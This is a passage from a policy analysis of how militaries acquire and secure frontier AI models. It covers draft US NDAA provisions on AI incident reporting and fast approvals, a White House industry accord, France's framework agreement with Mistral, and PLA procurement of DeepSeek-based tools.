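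The Pentagon could choose a rule between these two. The rule could cover every place that holds a complete set of the acquired model's weights and everyone who can copy them, but not the researchers' other machines. This would encourage the developer to keep fewer copies and give fewer people access, which are among the first steps Nevo and colleagues recommend. It would cost much less than isolating the whole company but protect the training data less well.

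### Incident reports and a 30-day target in the 2027 bill

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains two proposals that could affect these requirements. Both are drafts from May 2026 and may have changed since.

The first would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would include an AI system causing unintended harm, acting outside its approved limits, or behaving in a way that could foreseeably have caused serious harm. One official would receive the reports and sort them by how wide a response they need. For the most serious, the Pentagon would have to write a correction plan and confirm that the fixes were in place before continuing to use the system in operations.

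Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report faults in good faith. The Pentagon could not punish anyone or take action against a company's contract solely because of a report. This would reduce a supplier's incentive to hide faults, though officials could still act on the faults themselves.

The programme covers incidents arising from AI "within the Department of Defense", so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own tests. But if the Pentagon had been using GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved in the attack, the weakness revealed in testing could have counted as a vulnerability in a military system. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring suppliers to report serious incidents in their own laboratories that involve a model they have sold to the Pentagon or a closely related model.

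The second proposal would write the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models into law. CDAO would create a framework for testing, approving and installing AI on platforms that serve many parts of the department, such as GenAI.mil. The security tests would include simulated attacks and supply-chain checks. CDAO would also reuse earlier approvals and keep a register of each model's version and security status.

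The drafters tried to stop faster approval from displacing security by requiring the new framework to work with the policy under Section 1512 and the framework under Section 1513, and to comply with existing rules on testing. CDAO would have to measure how long each approval takes and report every year on its progress towards 30 days, but it would not have to report how many faults testers found or how many remained. If the Section 1513 security framework is still unfinished when the deadline takes effect, officials will also have little to integrate with the new framework.

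The House committee approved a bill containing both proposals on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists the incident programme among the bill's contents but does not mention the 30-day framework, which is only weak evidence that the House dropped the framework. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's bill instead called for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents.

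Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill in July because of the war with Iran and the level of spending. Staff from both chambers began negotiating a joint text in September anyway, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders expected to release the joint text within days. Neither proposal was law at that point, and the joint text could omit or rewrite both. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for about half a century, so some version of the bill will probably pass.

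### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press and other outlets reported that the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

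Unlike Section 1513, the accord does not depend on a defence contract. Anthropic signed it after the Pentagon had excluded the company from its supply chain. Section 1513's security requirements apply only to developers with a Pentagon agreement, so excluding a company can free it from them, however valuable its model weights are to a thief. The accord still gives Anthropic's auditor a reason to examine how the company protects its weights.

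An auditor who checks only that a company follows its own procedures may approve weak ones, as Microsoft's digital escorts suggest. Auditors could avoid this by stating which RAND security level a company meets and which attacks would still succeed. They could give the details to the government in confidence and publish only the level, so that the report doesn't help thieves.

### The contractors' objections and the Pentagon's buying power

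Contractors' most practical objection is that they already face too many security rules. In the same act, Congress told the Pentagon to remove duplicate and inconsistent cybersecurity requirements by June 2026, including those "unique to single contracts", according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters*. That instruction favours one common AI standard over terms negotiated with each developer. It could also discourage officials from adding useful clauses to individual agreements before the common standard is ready.

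Small companies have a stronger complaint than large ones. Ferraro reports that many contractors were unprepared for CMMC even after years of warning. In December 2026 Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade association CCIA, made a similar point about conflicting state AI laws, saying they could be particularly expensive for smaller businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A start-up that adapts an open model for the Army should not have to protect it as a secret, since anyone can download the original weights. Section 1513 allows for this by tying the requirements to the harm a theft would cause.

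Developers can also object that strict rules put companies that work with the military at a disadvantage, because rivals without a defence contract could do research faster. A general law would apply to both groups equally, but the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in December 2026, and Congress and the states were still arguing over who should write the rules. Kraus observes that most of the AI laws Congress has passed since 2022 were part of the annual defence bill. A requirement for contractors may therefore be the only binding security standard that Congress can agree on soon.

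Ferraro expects the Pentagon's standards to spread to the wider market because it is such a large customer. This is most likely if the requirements cover the training cluster. The military wants the same models as the public, so a developer would be unlikely to build one secure cluster for the Pentagon and train its commercial models on another. Banks and hospitals that use those models would then benefit from security they could not have demanded themselves, but they would not benefit from a rule that covered only the military's copy.

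The Pentagon spends much less on frontier models than its total budget suggests. Only about $2 million is publicly recorded under OpenAI's first agreement. If securing a cluster cost $500 million, no company would do it for the Pentagon's current spending alone. It might do it to get access to classified work or the government's help against spies, or because it expected much larger orders later. The Pentagon would have more influence if it applied the same requirements to all its suppliers at once, since a developer that refused would then leave the whole market to its rivals. If they all refused, the Pentagon would have to relax the requirements or give up the models.

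## Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China

In the American cases, developers keep control of their weights and negotiate with the military over how it may use their models. France has arranged to run models from Mistral, a French developer, on the state's own machines. China's armed forces can use DeepSeek's models without a contract because DeepSeek publishes the weights for anyone to download. Comparing these cases helps separate the effect of who holds the weights from the effect of whether a developer may refuse military work, as Anthropic did.

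### France's agreement with Mistral

In March 2025 Mistral signed a protocol with AMIAD, the French armed forces ministry's AI agency. The Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) describes plans to do joint research on subjects such as robotics and models that run inside equipment, and to turn some of Mistral's products into tools for French defence.

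The ministry then notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* explains that a framework agreement lets the ministry add tools over time instead of ordering a single system at the start.

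The armed forces and all the ministry's directorates and services may use Mistral's models and software. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reported that affiliated public bodies may also use them, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the Navy's hydrographic service. The Atomic Energy Commission designs France's nuclear warheads, so some of these users hold exceptionally sensitive data. Users also get access to Mistral's scientists and engineers, according to DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026).

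Mistral said its products would run on "France's own infrastructure", which would ensure "full control over critical data and technologies", Marchandon reported for Reuters. A copy of the weights must therefore sit on the state's machines. It is not publicly known whether officials may change that copy themselves or must ask Mistral. Mistral said it would fine-tune models for the ministry, so the company will make at least some of the changes.

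The Ministère des Armées already has one model that suits its own vocabulary. The model is part of GenIAl.intradef, an internal platform that answers questions and summarises, translates and transcribes documents, and the ministry promises to keep improving it. It is unclear whether Mistral made the model.

### Sovereignty and possession of the weights

French officials say the partnership will secure the "technological sovereignty" of French defence. In the March 2025 statement, this mainly means that France can develop and produce advanced AI with a French company. Mistral, in its statement, stresses control over data and machines. Both kinds of sovereignty protect France if a foreign company withdraws its service or a foreign government orders it to. Neither clearly settles what would happen if Mistral itself objected to a military use.

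Holding the weights would partly protect a customer from having its model withdrawn or changed. A supplier that hosts a model can close the customer's account or replace the model overnight. When the customer runs the weights on its own machines, the supplier can stop the model only if the surrounding software needs a licence key or a regular connection to the company. A French buyer could prohibit both requirements in the contract.

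Mistral would still decide whether to deliver the next model, repair a fault or send its engineers, as Anthropic could with Claude. The French state would be more independent than the Pentagon only if it also had the right and the skill to retrain the model. It could then stop the model from refusing an officer's requests, or repair a fault after Mistral had left.

The disadvantage is that the state has to guard the weights, and an agreement covering the whole ministry and its affiliates could lead to several copies. A thief who could not break into Mistral might try to steal the least protected copy instead. The loss would be small if Mistral had already published that model's weights, as it does with some models, but a version fine-tuned on military documents would be much more useful to a spy.

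The agreement gives Mistral a large customer and close contact with military researchers. Mistral also sells to the civilian side of the French state, which arranged a trial of its Mistral Medium model across several ministries, according to the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). Public accounts of the military agreement do not mention vetting of Mistral's staff or security rules for the computers it trains its models on. France may have set such rules privately. If it has not, the agreement protects the military's copy of a model much better than the original held by Mistral.

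### What Chinese procurement records show

Much of the evidence on China comes from notices in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) invites companies to bid for work. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices over six months in which the PLA explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. This is a tiny share of the total, since the PLA's procurement website posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters separately reviewed documents from 2025 and, in a report published by The Jerusalem Post, identified a dozen military tenders that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba.

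*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes some of the requests. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents, extract key information and analyse flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a practice network for hacking that would work with DeepSeek and other models and be capable of "intelligent attack".

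A procurement notice shows what a unit wants, but not whether the unit received it or whether it worked. McFaul and Bresnick say that public notices are not enough to support broad claims about how far the PLA has adopted AI. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, but Reuters could not verify this.

Some Chinese military researchers wrote in a defence journal that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, according to Cheung and Lau. Others feared that an enemy could manipulate a system built on openly published software. Their fear is reasonable, because American researchers can download the same model and search for inputs that mislead it. But Chinese inspectors can also examine the weights, which the buyer of a closed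 model may be unable to do.

### Buying from DeepSeek and using it for free

Most of the contracts Cheung and Lau studied went to integrators, private companies that build DeepSeek's models into military systems. An integrator can download the weights, adapt them to the PLA's computers and charge for the work. DeepSeek need not receive any money or know about the contract. A military unit with enough skill could download and adapt the weights itself.

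Recorded Future (2025) found that the PLA also very likely uses models from Meta and other foreign developers. This does not show that Meta agreed to help the Chinese military, and the use of a DeepSeek model in a PLA system is equally weak evidence that DeepSeek wants to help. A contract with the company, a payment to it, or work by its engineers on a military system would be evidence of a real purchase.

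When model weights are free, more of the security risk moves to the integrators. One of the most successful is Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT firm with 266 employees and permission to do classified work. In February 2026 the PLA barred it from military contracts for a year for submitting false documents in a bid. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), an article by the policy analyst Charles Sun, argues that when a model is freely available, the firms that adapt it fastest benefit most, and that this haste also tempts firms to exaggerate what they can do. A dishonest integrator could also tamper with the model. If the model was supposed to be unmodified, the PLA could detect tampering by comparing it with the published file, but fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a difference in a fine-tuned model would not prove tampering.

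### The allegation of direct support

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this went "above and beyond open-source access". According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carried the Reuters report, the official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus.

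The official's main evidence was that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry. Reuters could not verify the figure, and many or all of the references could come from integrators using the free weights. The claim about technology services would be much more serious, because it describes work by the company itself, but the official did not name an institution or produce a document. A State Department spokesperson repeated the allegation on the record in October 2025, but Reuters reported no new evidence.

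The allegation of direct support therefore rests on the word of a rival government. American intelligence agencies may well have proof that they cannot publish without exposing a source. But the United States was in a trade war with China when the official spoke, and had an interest in discrediting one of China's best-known AI companies.

In October, neither DeepSeek nor China's defence ministry answered Reuters' questions about military use. Chinese officials have since defended the company in general terms. In June 2026 Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now*. His colleague Mao Ning made the same complaint in October, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global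 Times. Neither statement confirms or denies that DeepSeek works for the military.

### Protection at home and bans abroad

DeepSeek publishes its model weights, but in 2025 its executives stopped some researchers from travelling abroad freely, according to three people cited in Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. Two others said the government of Zhejiang province had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that researchers had to surrender their passports, but it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule.

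The arrangement makes sense for a developer with public weights, since its remaining secrets are mostly its unreleased models and what its researchers know. The travel limits make it harder for a foreign spy or rival to recruit an employee at a conference. They also make it harder for an employee who objects to the company's work to leave the country, and could deter talented applicants.

Military work may have had little to do with these controls. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, citing Bloomberg, reported that by May 2026 other private Chinese AI companies were also asking their leading researchers for their passports, on the grounds that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. This suggests the authorities were protecting advanced AI in general, whether or not its developers had military customers.

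DeepSeek has lost government users abroad. Bureaus of the US Commerce Department banned it from staff devices in early 2025, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 26 July, telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The order does not cover the Pentagon or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* reports that Belgium, Italy and Taiwan had already banned officials from using DeepSeek, and that Canada, India and others had restricted it.

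The main argument for the American order is that an official's questions to DeepSeek could end up with Chinese intelligence, because the company's servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities broad access to private companies' systems. This argument does not apply to a copy of the weights on an American server. But the order also covers other companies' services that use DeepSeek's models, as The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) explains. For those, the department has to rely on its claim that the models may contain malware or other weaknesses.

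Press reports of the order do not mention DeepSeek's support for the PLA as a reason, so DeepSeek would probably have lost these users even if the PLA had never used its models. The lost commercial business is harder to estimate, and a ban cannot stop private users from downloading the weights.

The United States has been slower to impose trade restrictions. A government committee agreed in 2025 to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before selling it goods, software or technology. As of June 2026 the Trump administration had not done so because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). US policy on DeepSeek thus depended on diplomacy as well as on officials' beliefs about its military ties.

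### Who holds the weights and who can refuse

The table compares the French and Chinese arrangements with Claude's position on American classified networks before Anthropic's exclusion.

| | Claude | Mistral in France | DeepSeek in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the military's copy runs | Classified American networks | French state machines | Machines of any unit or contractor that downloads it |
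| Whether the developer can switch it off | No, according to Anthropic | Probably not, unless the software depends on Mistral | No |
| Who can alter it | Anthropic trains new versions and the Pentagon decides whether to install them | Mistral; the state's own rights are not public | Anyone with the weights |
| Whether the developer can refuse military work | Yes, but the Pentagon excluded it for doing so | Apparently, but no known dispute has tested this | It cannot stop use of published weights; its freedom to refuse direct help is doubtful |
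| Main security cost | More copies to guard | More copies to guard | An enemy can study the same model |

A military that holds a model's weights is largely safe from a sudden loss of service, even if it distrusts the developer. Mistral gives France little more protection of this kind than the Pentagon already had with Claude. A right to retrain the model would be a larger difference. The PLA has that right with DeepSeek's published weights, while France may or may not have it with Mistral's.

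A developer's freedom to refuse matters for work that still needs its cooperation, such as new models, repairs and training on military data. Anthropic could refuse and accept the consequences, but a Chinese company would find it hard to turn down a direct request from the state. Even proof that DeepSeek had helped the PLA would therefore not confirm the American official's claim that it did so "willingly".

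A developer's refusal can also protect the customer. Anthropic withheld Claude from autonomous warfare partly because it thought the model was not reliable enough. Chinese researchers found DeepSeek's V3 too aggressive in assigning targets, but even if DeepSeek's engineers agree, they cannot withhold the model from that task, because the PLA already has it. They could publish a warning, but the PLA's own testers would have to decide whether to act on it.
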